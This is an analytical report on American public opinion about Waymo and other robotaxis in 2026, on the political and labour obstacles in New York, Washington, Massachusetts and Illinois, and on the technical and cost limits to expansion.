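San Francisco has the clearest shift in favour. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by the advocacy group GrowSF, reports residents' support for allowing driverless vehicles "to operate on San Francisco roads and provide passenger service". Support rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, and strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 percent. The first poll came a month before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, so the crash did not cause the low initial support. Mass Transit reports that a later poll for the San Francisco Chronicle also found largely positive views.

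Los Angeles has had robotaxis for less time than San Francisco, and people there remain doubtful. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. Only 9 percent considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Many county residents live outside Waymo's operating area, which may explain part of the contrast with San Francisco.

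In the same survey, however, more women rated driverless services safe from harassment or crime (21 percent) than said the same of Uber and Lyft (13 percent). Still, 56 percent of women living in Waymo's service areas told the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report that the technology worried them more than harassment or assault by a human driver, according to Kothari in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*.

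A Texas poll in June 2026 found support for self-driving vehicles in principle, and for stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies (Ardary, *Poll*, 2026). In Denver, the Colorado Polling Institute surveyed 400 likely voters in mid-August 2026, when Waymo had not yet opened to the public there. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 58 percent of those who had never ridden in a robotaxi said they were unlikely to, 32 percent said they were likely to, and 10 percent had already ridden. These figures add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all voters surveyed, which would mean that about 64 percent of those who had not ridden said they were unlikely to.

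City & State's *Poll* (2026) reports that 32 percent of 500 New York City residents surveyed by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report in January 2026 were interested in riding in a robotaxi. New Yorkers may be no more reluctant than other Americans, since YouGov found in May that 32 percent of people nationally would definitely or probably want to ride in one. But WSHU's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) reports that a statewide Siena Research Institute poll found self-driving cars "deeply unpopular".

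YouGov's regional figures give a rough idea of opinion around Boston and New York. In May 2026, 24 percent of people in the Northeast supported driverless taxis in their own city and 61 percent opposed them, compared with 38 and 42 percent in the West. The share of people in the Northeast who were "very worried" about driverless cars rose from 30 percent in September 2025, the lowest of any region, to 44 percent in May, the highest. Political disputes over robotaxis in New York and Massachusetts may have raised concern, but each regional figure comes from only about 200 people.

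### Riders and non-riders

Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports the largest recent survey to compare riders with non-riders, which covered 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 72 percent of people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. Pew found a similar gap, with 40 percent of riders extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of non-riders.

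Companies often cite such gaps as evidence that experience builds trust, but people who already trust the cars are more likely to choose to ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8 percent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 65 or over. The figure was 18.1 percent for people with graduate degrees and 3.1 percent for those with some college or an associate degree. Younger and better-educated people also tend to be more comfortable with the technology.

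This self-selection could produce the whole gap. Seven percent of adults had ridden, so comfortable riders made up about 5 percent of all adults and comfortable non-riders about 20 percent. If riding never changed anyone's mind, one in five comfortable people had chosen to take a ride, compared with about one in 40 of everyone else. That eightfold difference is large but not absurd, given that 25-to-44-year-olds were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 65. The true effect of a ride is probably between zero and the full 51 points.

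Some of the reported riders may never have been in a robotaxi. Gallup's figure of 10 percent would mean about 27 million adults. Even if every ride carried one new passenger, Waymo would need about a year to carry that many people at half a million rides a week, a pace it reached only in March 2026. Some respondents were probably thinking of a Tesla with a person at the wheel.

Comparing cities avoids the bias from who chooses to ride, but companies also choose where to operate. In 2024 JD Power found that 34 percent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident in the technology, compared with 20 percent of people in places without them. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report found that 52 percent of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. At least part of the gap probably existed before the cars arrived, because Waymo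 started in large cities, where people seem more willing to try robotaxis. Marist found that 31 percent of big-city residents were "very likely" to try one, compared with 14 percent in suburbs.

San Francisco's rise is better evidence that exposure matters, because both polls covered the same city. But they did not follow the same individuals, and Cruise had left the city between them, so residents were judging a different set of cars.

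None of these studies tracked the same people before and after their first ride. Waymo could run such a test cheaply, because it often admits people in new cities from a waiting list. If it picked the first riders at random and surveyed everyone on the list a month later, the difference between those invited and those still waiting would show the effect of access. However, the result would apply only to people keen enough to join the list, not to the 43 percent of Americans who are not at all comfortable.

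Riding also does not seem to change people's view that communities should have a say in how artificial intelligence is used in transport. Three in four Americans hold this view, and Batur and Pendyala found that riders were just as likely to hold it as non-riders. More rides may therefore bring companies more customers without reducing the demand for local control.

### Why ridership can grow despite distrust

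Waymo doubled its weekly paid rides between April 2025 and March 2026, while most Americans still told pollsters they would not feel comfortable in a self-driving car. The service can grow despite this discomfort because it needs very few riders. If each of its half a million weekly rides carried a different adult, Waymo would serve about 0.2 percent of American adults. The 7 percent who told Pew they would be extremely or very comfortable are about 19 million people, enough for many years of growth at that scale.

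People choose other advantages of driverless taxis more often than safety. In YouGov's May poll, the most common choices were not having to tip (45 percent), availability at all hours (40 percent) and no social interaction (34 percent). Only 17 percent chose fewer accidents, although safety is the main public argument for faster deployment.

Trust also depends on the task. JD Power found that 54 percent of people had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31 percent had high trust in one to transport children. People who would hesitate to put their children in one may still be willing to ride in one themselves.

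YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* also found a split between opinion and use in late 2026. Waymo's public image had worsened over the year, while more people were considering using it. News of school-bus violations and closed freeways could easily harm a company's image among people who were never going to ride, while a launch in a new city gives others their first chance to ride.

Ridership is still a poor measure of public consent, because the pedestrians and drivers around the car do not get to choose as its passengers do. In YouGov's poll, 62 percent of people said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, and 61 percent said they would feel unsafe as a passenger.

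### Cones, fires and eggs

Attacks on robotaxis are a more dramatic sign of hostility, but very few people carry them out, and their reasons differ. In San Francisco's early years with robotaxis, critics put traffic cones on the cars' hoods to immobilise them. Mass Transit says that some residents saw the cars as a symbol of gentrification, and that others objected to their reputation for blocking emergency vehicles.

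It is much less clear why people burned several Waymo cars in central Los Angeles in June 2025. They did so during protests against federal immigration raids, which had nothing to do with automated driving. Some protesters may associate a robotaxi's cameras with police surveillance, and the car belongs to a large technology company. It is also an easy target, because it stops when people surround it and has no driver who might be hurt or fight back. Without evidence from the people who lit the fires, it would be wrong to count the fires as a protest against losing jobs to robotaxis.

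The website InsideEVs reported in December 2026 that a man in Denver had been throwing eggs at Waymo's cars for months. One person can carry out many attacks, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of how many people in a city dislike the cars.

### Whether opinion decides policy

By December 2026 Waymo served nine Southern cities and no Midwestern ones, although public support for driverless taxis was similar in the two regions. In May, 31 percent of Midwesterners and 30 percent of Southerners supported them in their own city, and opposition was slightly higher in the South. State law, winter weather and the company's own priorities must explain most of the difference in service. Voters' party loyalties explain little of it, since support was 34 percent among Democrats and 37 percent among Republicans.

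In New York, it is hard to separate the effect of public opinion from that of organised pressure. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a plan for limited robotaxi services outside New York City, a few weeks after proposing it. The Siena poll had come out earlier that month, but her spokesperson cited a lack of support among "stakeholders, including in the Legislature". Route Fifty's *Across New York, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins* (2026) cites a New York Times report that she was seeking labour support for changes to car insurance at the time. Labour groups could offer that support in return for her dropping the plan, while the average voter had nothing similar to offer. The poll probably made it easier for her to give way, because few voters would miss the plan.

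Americans with strong views on driverless taxis are also mostly opposed. Thirty percent strongly oppose having them in their city, and only 8 percent strongly support it. In San Francisco, where the cars have operated for years, 38 percent strongly support them and 16 percent strongly oppose them. A politician who keeps robotaxis out of a new city therefore risks little, but one who tried to remove them from San Francisco would probably anger many passengers.

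The choice between admitting the cars and banning them also fits public opinion badly. In May, 71 percent of Americans wanted driverless cars to be more heavily regulated, while 51 percent opposed driverless taxis in their city. At least a fifth of the public therefore wanted stricter rules but did not oppose the service. A law that allowed robotaxis under strict conditions might win more support than either side's preferred bill.

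## What stopped robotaxis in New York, Washington, Massachusetts and Illinois

Existing law already kept robotaxis out of New York, Washington, Massachusetts and Illinois, so opponents only had to block a change rather than win a majority for a ban. One official or a small committee was often enough to do this. In Washington, a bill that would have allowed robotaxis under strict conditions reached a city council committee in November 2026 and failed on a tied vote. It would have capped fleets, taxed mileage and given rideshare drivers a right to organise. Proposals in the three states had not come to a vote.

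### Who can say no in New York City

State law has to change before a driverless taxi can carry anyone in New York City. *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1226* requires a driver to keep a hand on the steering mechanism whenever a car is moving, except for a disabled driver using a prosthetic device or aid. Companies may test self-driving cars with an operator ready to take over, but they need permits from both the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the city's transport department. To carry paying passengers, they also need a licence from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. The legislature and the governor therefore decide whether a driverless service can exist, and the mayor, whose appointees run both city agencies, can delay even a supervised one.

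New York City began taking applications for test permits in March 2024, under Mayor Eric Adams, and required a trained driver behind the wheel at all times (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases Requirements, Opens Permit Applications for Responsible Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2024). In August 2025 it let Waymo test eight cars in Downtown Brooklyn and in Manhattan south of 112th Street. The permit was due to end in December, but the city extended it to 31 March 2026, three months into the term of the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani. City & State (2025) reported that few people expected him to welcome the cars. He had gone on hunger strike with taxi workers to win relief from their medallion debts, and they had campaigned for him.

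The tests stopped when Waymo's city permit expired. Streetsblog NYC (2026) and the Transport Workers Union, which had called for an end to testing, both say that the city declined to renew it. *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026), from the local news site *The City*, adds that Waymo's state permit expired on the same day and that the company was waiting for lawmakers to renew the state's testing programme in a budget they were still negotiating. Waymo therefore could not have continued testing in April even with a new city permit.

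The state obstacle seems to have been temporary. BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 10008* summarises a later version of the budget bill that extends the testing law, and lawmakers eventually approved a budget. The city's permit was still expired in September, so since the budget passed, Mamdani's administration has been the more likely obstacle. Waymo's own choice may also have played a part, because the company had said only that it would evaluate its operations in the city once the state acted.

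Mamdani's stated position stops short of a ban. A spokesman for his transport department said policy on the cars would "center workers and their well-being". The mayor will weigh taxi drivers' interests when he decides on rules, according to a New York Times report cited in *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026). The city licenses close to 180,000 taxi and for-hire drivers, so he would have a large constituency behind him if he took their side.

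### What the New York test showed about safety

Vital City, a New York policy journal, argues that Waymo "passed the road test but failed the politics", citing the company's report of no collisions in seven months. The test was too small to show that Waymo had passed the road test. If all eight cars had driven 150 miles every day, they would have covered about 256,000 miles. By Waymo's own benchmark, human drivers would average about one injury crash over that distance, and would have none more than a third of the time. A trained specialist was also at the wheel throughout. Waymo declined to share its findings from the test with The City, which made it harder for others to argue that the cars had handled Manhattan well.

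Waymo's critics also damaged their own case. In July 2026 a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). It still compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, so it cannot show how safe the cars would be there. Both versions came out months after the permits had lapsed, so the study can't have caused the lapse.

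The permit rules also treat similar-looking cars very differently. In September 2026 Tesla's Cybercabs began appearing in Manhattan and Brooklyn, with steering wheels and a person in the driver's seat. Tesla had not told the transport department. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the department said the company needed no permit because it was testing a supervised feature rather than an autonomous system. The distinction is sound in law, since the person in the Tesla is legally driving. But it lets Tesla gain experience on New York's streets without a permit, while Waymo, which also had a person at the wheel, needed permission from two governments.

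### Governor Hochul's plan for the rest of the state

Governor Kathy Hochul's January 2026 budget proposed a pilot of driverless for-hire cars outside New York City. Towns and cities could have opted in, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles would have run the programme, and each company would have paid $1 million to take part.

New York's pilot would have allowed less than the political reaction suggests. It would have begun a year after the budget became law and expired on 1 April 2028, according to New York State's memorandum on the bill. The state's budget is due by 1 April, so even an on-time budget would have allowed only about 12 months of service. A company with 50 cars, each giving 18 rides a day, would have provided about 330,000 rides in that time and paid about $3 a ride for the permit alone. Waymo would probably have accepted a loss to establish itself in the state, and could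 have hoped legislators would extend the pilot once people were using it.

Some groups wanted changes but did not reject the idea. A joint letter to legislators, *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization* (2026), urged caution and objected that the plan let the motor vehicles commissioner define what counted as local support. It called instead for a formal resolution from the town board, city council or county legislature.

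Hochul withdrew the pilot on 19 February, before either chamber had published its response to the budget. Her spokesman said "the support was not there to advance this proposal", though no vote was held to test this. Newsday names taxi drivers, labour groups and some legislators as opponents. Karines Reyes, an Assembly member who had sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis outright, said she and her colleagues had not yet discussed the plan as a group, and supposed that the governor was hearing from people outside the legislature. The political strategist Jack O'Donnell called the withdrawal "almost unprecedented" in Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026).

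Jeremy Cooney, who chairs the State Senate's transport committee, called the plan "a real opportunity", and disability advocates questioned its withdrawal. A business group in central New York argued that robotaxis could fill gaps in places too spread out for good public transport. Supporters can still pursue stand-alone bills. In May the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law*, introduced at the request of Assembly member McDonald, proposed temporary rules for fully autonomous vehicles. But a 2021 bill that would have lifted the human-driver requirement has never advanced, and stand-alone bills lack the main advantage of budget items, which is that legislators tend to accept them as part of a larger bargain.

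Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's absence to the taxi lobby. This explanation fits the city, where drivers have medallion debts and influence with the mayor. It fits the withdrawn pilot less well, because the pilot excluded New York City, where most of those drivers work. Taxi groups could reasonably have feared that robotaxis in Buffalo would lead to robotaxis in Manhattan, but other unions and the governor's wider negotiations probably mattered more.

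### Lobbying money in New York

Jefferson (2026) reports in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* that the two companies together spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026. Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group funded by Uber, spent most of it on a campaign unrelated to robotaxis, which sought to reduce car insurance costs by limiting what crash victims can claim.

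| Who spent the money, January to June 2026 | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens for Affordable Rates | $12.7 million | Car insurance |
| Uber, apart from its payments to that group | $1.2 million | Mostly advertising, with no breakdown by subject |
| Waymo | $1.1 million | Robotaxis |

Robotaxis therefore account for at least 7 percent of the total, or about 15 percent if all of Uber's remaining money was for robotaxis. Some of Waymo's share probably came after Hochul withdrew the pilot, since the filing runs to the end of June. Waymo had also spent more than $3 million on city and state lobbying by September 2025, according to The City.

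Jefferson argues that the results tracked spending, because Uber won most of the insurance changes it wanted while Waymo lost the pilot. Two outcomes are weak evidence for this. The state's trial lawyers spent $715,000, less than Waymo, but had a partial win when lawmakers dropped one of the three insurance changes Hochul had proposed.

The insurance campaign may still have affected robotaxis indirectly, because Hochul was reportedly seeking labour's support for it. Uber's group also spent almost $12 million on advertising and other support for her primary campaign between January and June. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, welcomed the end of the pilot and backs a ban on robotaxis. All of this gave the governor reasons to drop a plan that irritated both labour and Uber. But no document or participant has shown that she dropped it in exchange for support, and opposition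 from legislators would have been reason enough.

Waymo has since changed its approach. In September 2026 a new group, A Better Road Forward, began to campaign for driverless cars across the state with money and advice from the company. Its advisory board includes Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the New York City Council; Mark Schroeder, a former head of the state's motor vehicles department; and a leader of the Buffalo branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Schroeder said his experience with a unionised staff of 3,000 would help him talk to the labour groups that opposed the pilot, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026). The choice of board members suggests that Waymo thinks it needs better political relationships in New York more than it needs better technical evidence, though the appointments alone do not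 give drivers anything they have asked for.

### Washington's bill and the tied vote

Washington DC's council acts as both a city council and a state legislature, so Congress, which reviews the city's laws, can overrule it on robotaxis, but no state government can. For years the obstacle was an overdue study, which the city's transport department delivered in April 2026. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, introduced his bill the following month. More than 80 people and organisations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July.

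Allen published a heavily revised version on 10 November, two days before his committee voted. Rogers describes some changes that favoured the companies and others that favoured the drivers.

| | Bill of May 2026 | Version dated 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cap | 200 cars per company, which the transport department could later raise | 200 per company and 800 in the city, which only a new law could raise |
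| Tax per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Application and permit fees | $6 million per company | $15,000, plus $750 per car |
| Right to organise | none | rideshare drivers, and contractors who maintain the cars or chargers |
| Training for displaced drivers | half of the revenue after costs | a quarter, for the first three years |
| If the transport department misses a deadline | no automatic result | the application counts as approved |
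| Wheelchair-accessible cars | no deadline | first cars by 2032 at the latest, and a fifth of each fleet by 2034 |

The new fees would have cut the cost of entry for a company with 200 cars from $6 million to $165,000. In return, the company could no longer have expanded its fleet without going back to the council. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs would keep perhaps a third of the cars off the road at any time, leaving about 130 of each company's 200 in service.

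Drivers gained the right to organise, but in answering the companies' complaint about fees, Allen shrank the fund for retraining drivers. If 800 cars each drove 150 miles a day, the companies would pay about $3.3 million a year in mileage tax and $600,000 in car fees. The fund would get a quarter of that, about $1 million, or roughly $300 for each of the 3,200 drivers whose work the cars might do, before the city deducts its costs. On the same assumptions, the May version would have raised about $2,300 per driver.

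On 12 November the committee split 3–3, so the motion failed. One more vote would have sent the bill to the full 13-member council. Collins reports that members and activists raised concerns about job losses and public safety, and that workforce development was a central question before the vote. The smaller training fund may have made that question harder to answer. The short time between the new text and the vote could also have discouraged a hesitant member, though the main idea had been before the council since May.

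Doni Crawford, an interim council member, lost her election and left between the hearing and the autumn session, according to *The Collins D.C. Council Report* (Collins, 2026). Her departure may have altered the balance on the full council, but there is no evidence that it decided the committee's vote.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the Washington council's current two-year period ends at the end of 2026. Permanent laws need two votes of the full council at least 13 days apart, so as of early December the bill was very unlikely to be revived before the new year. A member can introduce a new bill in January, when newly elected members take their seats, and can reuse Allen's text.

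Robotaxis would not have reached Washington quickly even if the vote had succeeded. The city would have had to fund the law in its budget, obtain the mayor's signature and wait out a 30-day congressional review. The transport department would then have had 60 days to publish applications for driverless tests and 225 days to open applications for paid service. Each company would have needed at least 90 days of tests and 75,000 driverless miles in the city, which six cars could cover in less than three months. Rogers concludes that paid rides were unlikely before 2028. Washington has therefore not yet lost any rides because of the tied vote, and if a similar bill passed early in 2027, the delay might be only a few months.

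### The clause that Massachusetts left out

Massachusetts allows self-driving cars only for tests with an operator on board. In spring 2026 Governor Maura Healey's administration considered changing that through her economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act. Her economic development secretary, Eric Paley, put the idea to labour leaders in a series of meetings. They rejected it, saying it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026). The bill did not include permission for driverless cars, and neither chamber of the legislature added it.

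This became public only on 30 November 2026, when the Boston Globe reported it. Wilkins relies on the Globe, and Bennett's account, published the same morning, matches it closely, so the two articles are not independent confirmation. In his statement, Paley mentioned listening to labour, employers and communities, but did not say that the unions had changed his mind.

The dates make it somewhat unclear what the unions stopped. Healey (2026) sent the bill to the legislature on 16 April, while Bennett places the meetings in April and May, so some of them must have taken place after the bill was public without the clause. The administration may have given up the idea early and kept talking, or it may still have hoped to add the clause while the legislature worked on the bill. In the second case, legislators as well as the governor would have had a chance to revive it and chosen not to.

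Labour had influence even before the rideshare drivers' union could bargain with Uber or Lyft. *'This affects our income'* (Adame, 2026) reports that drivers voted to form the App Drivers Union only in May, a few weeks after the bill was filed. But the union already represented a large group of potential voters and had the backing of established unions. Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

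Paley's background makes it less likely that the administration simply lacked interest. He was a venture capitalist before he joined the cabinet, and he told an industry audience that he had invested in Uber and been among the first investors in Cruise (MASSterList). Agency Checklists (2026) reported that he cited Waymo's data while moderating a panel in February. One of his panellists, the consultant Jane Lappin, said that before launching in the state, companies needed to be more open about how their crashes happened.

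Other routes remain formally open. Bills from Representatives Daniel Cahill and Natalie Blais and Senator William Driscoll would let the state license driverless cars, treat the software as the legal driver and require insurance. They would also bar cities from banning the cars, according to the Worcester Business Journal. Boston councillors have proposed an ordinance requiring a human safety operator in each car and a study of the effects on the city. The state bills would presumably override such a rule, so a city that wants a say has a reason to oppose them even if it doesn't object to robotaxis.

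Opponents kept up the pressure after the clause was dropped. A coalition called Labor United Against Waymo paid for a poll in June that found three quarters of the state's voters, and two thirds of Boston's, opposed driverless vehicles, MASSterList reported. The coalition had an interest in the result, but YouGov also found 61 percent opposed across the Northeast. In October, drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge, and several groups warned the city's transport committee of economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*). These events came after the administration's decision in the spring, so they can't have caused it, but they do make it politically harder for Healey to reopen the question. In November, she named protecting workers and jobs "in the face of AI" as a priority for her second term.

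### The Illinois pilot bill

Illinois also requires an operator in the car, and state law stops Chicago from setting its own rules. State representative Kam Buckner introduced a bill in 2026 to create a pilot. On 16 November it was still in the House Rules Committee, which controls whether a bill moves on to a hearing (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). The legislature could have taken up the bill during the three days it was due to meet that week, but Chicago still had no driverless service in December.

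Buckner described his plan as "a very controlled program with a certain number of cars on the road", which would produce data for later rules. He also wrote to the region's new public transport agency about how robotaxis could work alongside buses and trains. This makes sense in Chicago, where parts of the South and West Sides are far from both. The Active Transportation Alliance, which campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport, agrees that the cars could fill such gaps, but it worries about extra traffic and wants cities to have some control.

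Unions strongly oppose robotaxis. In spring 2026 the Service Employees International Union helped to pass a law that lets the state's rideshare drivers unionise. Genie Kastrup of the App Drivers Union told Shepherd that drivers "are not labor costs to be automated away". In response, Waymo promises hundreds of full-time jobs and says it is talking to labour as well as to officials.

Meanwhile, Waymo has been mapping Chicago's streets since February with human-driven cars. By November it was using the Ojai, a van-like model designed for winter weather. Mapping needs no new law because a human is driving, and it lets Waymo complete the first stage of a launch while it waits. If the legislature passed a pilot in 2027, Waymo would already have mapped streets in the city, but it would still have to test its software there.

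### Comparing the four cases

| | New York | Washington | Massachusetts | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal default | Hand on the wheel; tests with an operator | No permit for driverless cars | Tests with an operator only | Tests with an operator only |
| What kept the default in place | Governor withdrew her pilot, February 2026 | Committee tied 3–3, November 2026 | Administration dropped its clause, spring 2026 | Bill stayed in the Rules Committee |
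| Organised drivers | Taxi alliance and an Uber-backed guild | No right to bargain as contractors | Union certified in May 2026 | Law allowing a union passed in spring 2026 |
| Role of taxi owners and drivers | Strong, especially in the city | None documented | None documented | None documented |
| Reason that officials gave | Too little support | Jobs, training and safety | None directly | None |

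Labour opposed the proposals in all four places, but its formal strength varied. Washington's rideshare drivers had no right to bargain, and the bill failed even though it would have given them that right. In Massachusetts and Illinois, the new rideshare unions were only starting to form. Their influence came from political organisation and alliances with older unions, which counting union contracts would miss.

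All four places held elections in 2026, which gave politicians a reason to avoid a fight with organised workers. Hochul withdrew her pilot four months before a primary, and Paley's talks took place about half a year before Healey's election. The Washington vote is harder to explain this way because it came nine days after the general election. If the campaign had been the main obstacle, members should have found it easier to vote yes. The Illinois bill was also stuck in November, when legislators still had their post-election session to come.

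Waymo's failures on the road may have given opponents arguments, but the public record does not show that any of the four decisions was based on them. Hochul's decision came soon after the San Francisco power cut and the first reports about school buses, but her office mentioned only the level of support. California issued its freeway order the day before the Washington vote and made it public five days after the vote, so the order cannot have influenced members unless somebody told them privately. Members could have seen the widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police vehicles, and Collins lists public safety among the concerns.

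The evidence for labour's role is uneven. In New York the governor's office confirmed that opposition led to the withdrawal, and reporters identified labour groups among the opponents. For Massachusetts the causal claim comes from one newspaper's reporting, which the administration has not contradicted. In Washington the split vote and the concerns about jobs are on record, but jobs were not the only concern. The evidence is weakest in Illinois, where many bills stall in the Rules Committee and nobody has said publicly why this one did. Elections, campaign money and personal ties could plausibly have had an effect in each case, but this is inferred from the timing and from who stood to gain.

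### California as a counterexample

Strong unions do not always keep robotaxis out. In California, unions twice got bills requiring human drivers in heavy vehicles through the legislature, yet San Francisco and Los Angeles have two of Waymo's three largest fleets. Those bills are better evidence of political strength than anything unions achieved on driverless cars in Massachusetts or Illinois, where they never had to win a vote. Unions have not kept robotaxis out of Las Vegas either, although its hospitality workers' union is among the best organised in the country.

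The main difference is that the companies needed a new law in Massachusetts and New York, while in California the unions needed one to stop Waymo. California's legislature had already left permits to state agencies, which judged Waymo's applications against published criteria. Unions got two bills through the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. In Massachusetts and New York, unions could succeed by persuading a governor to leave the legal change the companies needed out of a bill.

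If that explanation is right, the same union campaign would have had much less effect in New York if the legislature had given an agency the power to issue driverless permits years earlier. The comparison with California cannot prove this, because the states differ in other ways too. Waymo is based in California and had tested its cars on local roads for years before it asked to charge fares. A restrictive or silent law also doesn't always keep driverless cars out, since legislators can change it, as Kentucky's did in 2024 when they permitted driverless cars. Labour opposition seems to have been most effective where companies needed new legislation and the politicians who controlled it depended on union support.

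Allen's bill would have moved Washington part of the way towards California's arrangement. The transport department would have decided on each application, and any application it didn't answer would have been approved. But a company that wanted more than 200 cars would have had to return to the council, giving the unions another opportunity to bargain or refuse.

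## Technical and commercial limits on expansion

A change in the law would not immediately bring robotaxis to Boston or Chicago. Arizona, Texas, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee all allowed driverless cars by the end of 2019, yet Phoenix was the only city in those states where Waymo carried the public before 2025. A company with full legal permission may still lack enough cars, a place to charge them or software that can handle snow.

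Waymo also missed its own targets in 2026, mostly in places that already allowed its service. In February its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, Electrek reported. In early December it was providing about half that many.

### Snow and floods

Snow can cover the road surface, reduce the tyres' grip, pile up at the roadside and block sensors. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heaters and cleaning devices to keep the sensors clear, and software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking.

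By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and northern Michigan. Those miles are useful for training software but far too few to compare its safety with that of human drivers, because on Waymo's own benchmark humans would average less than one injury crash in 100,000 miles on city streets.

Denver, which opened to invited riders in September 2026, is the only one of Waymo's 15 cities with regular heavy snow. Waymo says it will set rules for when its cars run, based on local conditions, so it may suspend service on the worst days.

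Heavy rain has interrupted service even in San Francisco, which Waymo knows well. On 18 November 2026, Waymo stopped rides there after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it closed the whole Bay Area service before a storm and exceptionally high tides (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). The second closure probably prevented few trips, because city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Such closures make a robotaxi a poor substitute for owning a car, though they do not prevent a launch.

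### New streets and small operating areas

Waymo uses the same driving software everywhere, so most of what it learns in one city carries over to the next. It still has to map and test in each new city, but in 2026 it could extend an existing service quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five markets within a week.

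However, many of Waymo's operating areas remain small. According to the September estimates that Herger relayed, Waymo covered about 350 square miles in Phoenix but only about 50 of Houston's roughly 640. Texas did not impose the Houston boundary. Waymo's service was legal there and had officially launched, but most people in the city could not use it from home.

### The supply and cost of cars

Waymo had about 2,500 cars in February 2026 and about 4,000 in October, a net gain of fewer than 200 a month. To reach its planned 20,000 by the end of 2027, it must add about 1,100 a month. Waymo (2026) said in February that its factory near Phoenix was starting to scale up towards a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year, which would be enough to meet the plan. But nothing in the fleet's growth suggests that the factory was producing at close to that rate by autumn.

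Expansion into colder cities also depends on the Ojai, Waymo's model for winter weather, because the company's older Jaguars could not be expected to work through the winter in Detroit or Minneapolis. About 300 Ojais were in commercial service in late summer, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). They made up less than a tenth of the fleet.

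The Ojai is cheaper than the Jaguar. These figures come from The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*, and the first row is a Morgan Stanley estimate.

| | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Complete robotaxi | about $200,000 | about $125,000 |
| Base vehicle | $75,000 | $38,000 |
| Driving hardware | not given | under $20,000 expected |

The Ojai's two cost components add up to less than half of the estimated total. Assembly and import costs may explain some of the gap, since the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds the base vehicle. Another possible explanation is that Waymo has not yet reached its hardware cost target. Electrek reports that the Ojai has 13 cameras instead of 29, and four lidars, which measure distance with lasers, instead of five.

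Money for cars does not seem to be the main constraint on expansion. Another 16,000 cars would cost $2 billion at $125,000 each. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October 2026 and plans to spend some of it on the larger fleet, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

### Depots, remote staff and airports

Robotaxis need somewhere to charge and be cleaned, close enough to passengers that the cars don't drive many miles empty. If a third of the cars are off the road at any time, as Rogers estimated for Washington, a national fleet of 20,000 would need space for more than 6,000 at once.

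Electricity also constrains each site. If a car drives 140 miles a day and uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours per mile, 200 cars need about 11 megawatt-hours a day. Charging them mostly overnight would take roughly a megawatt, so the company needs a site with a large grid connection before it can run even a modest fleet. The Ojai should ease the problem a little, because it charges faster and is easier to clean and repair than the Jaguar.

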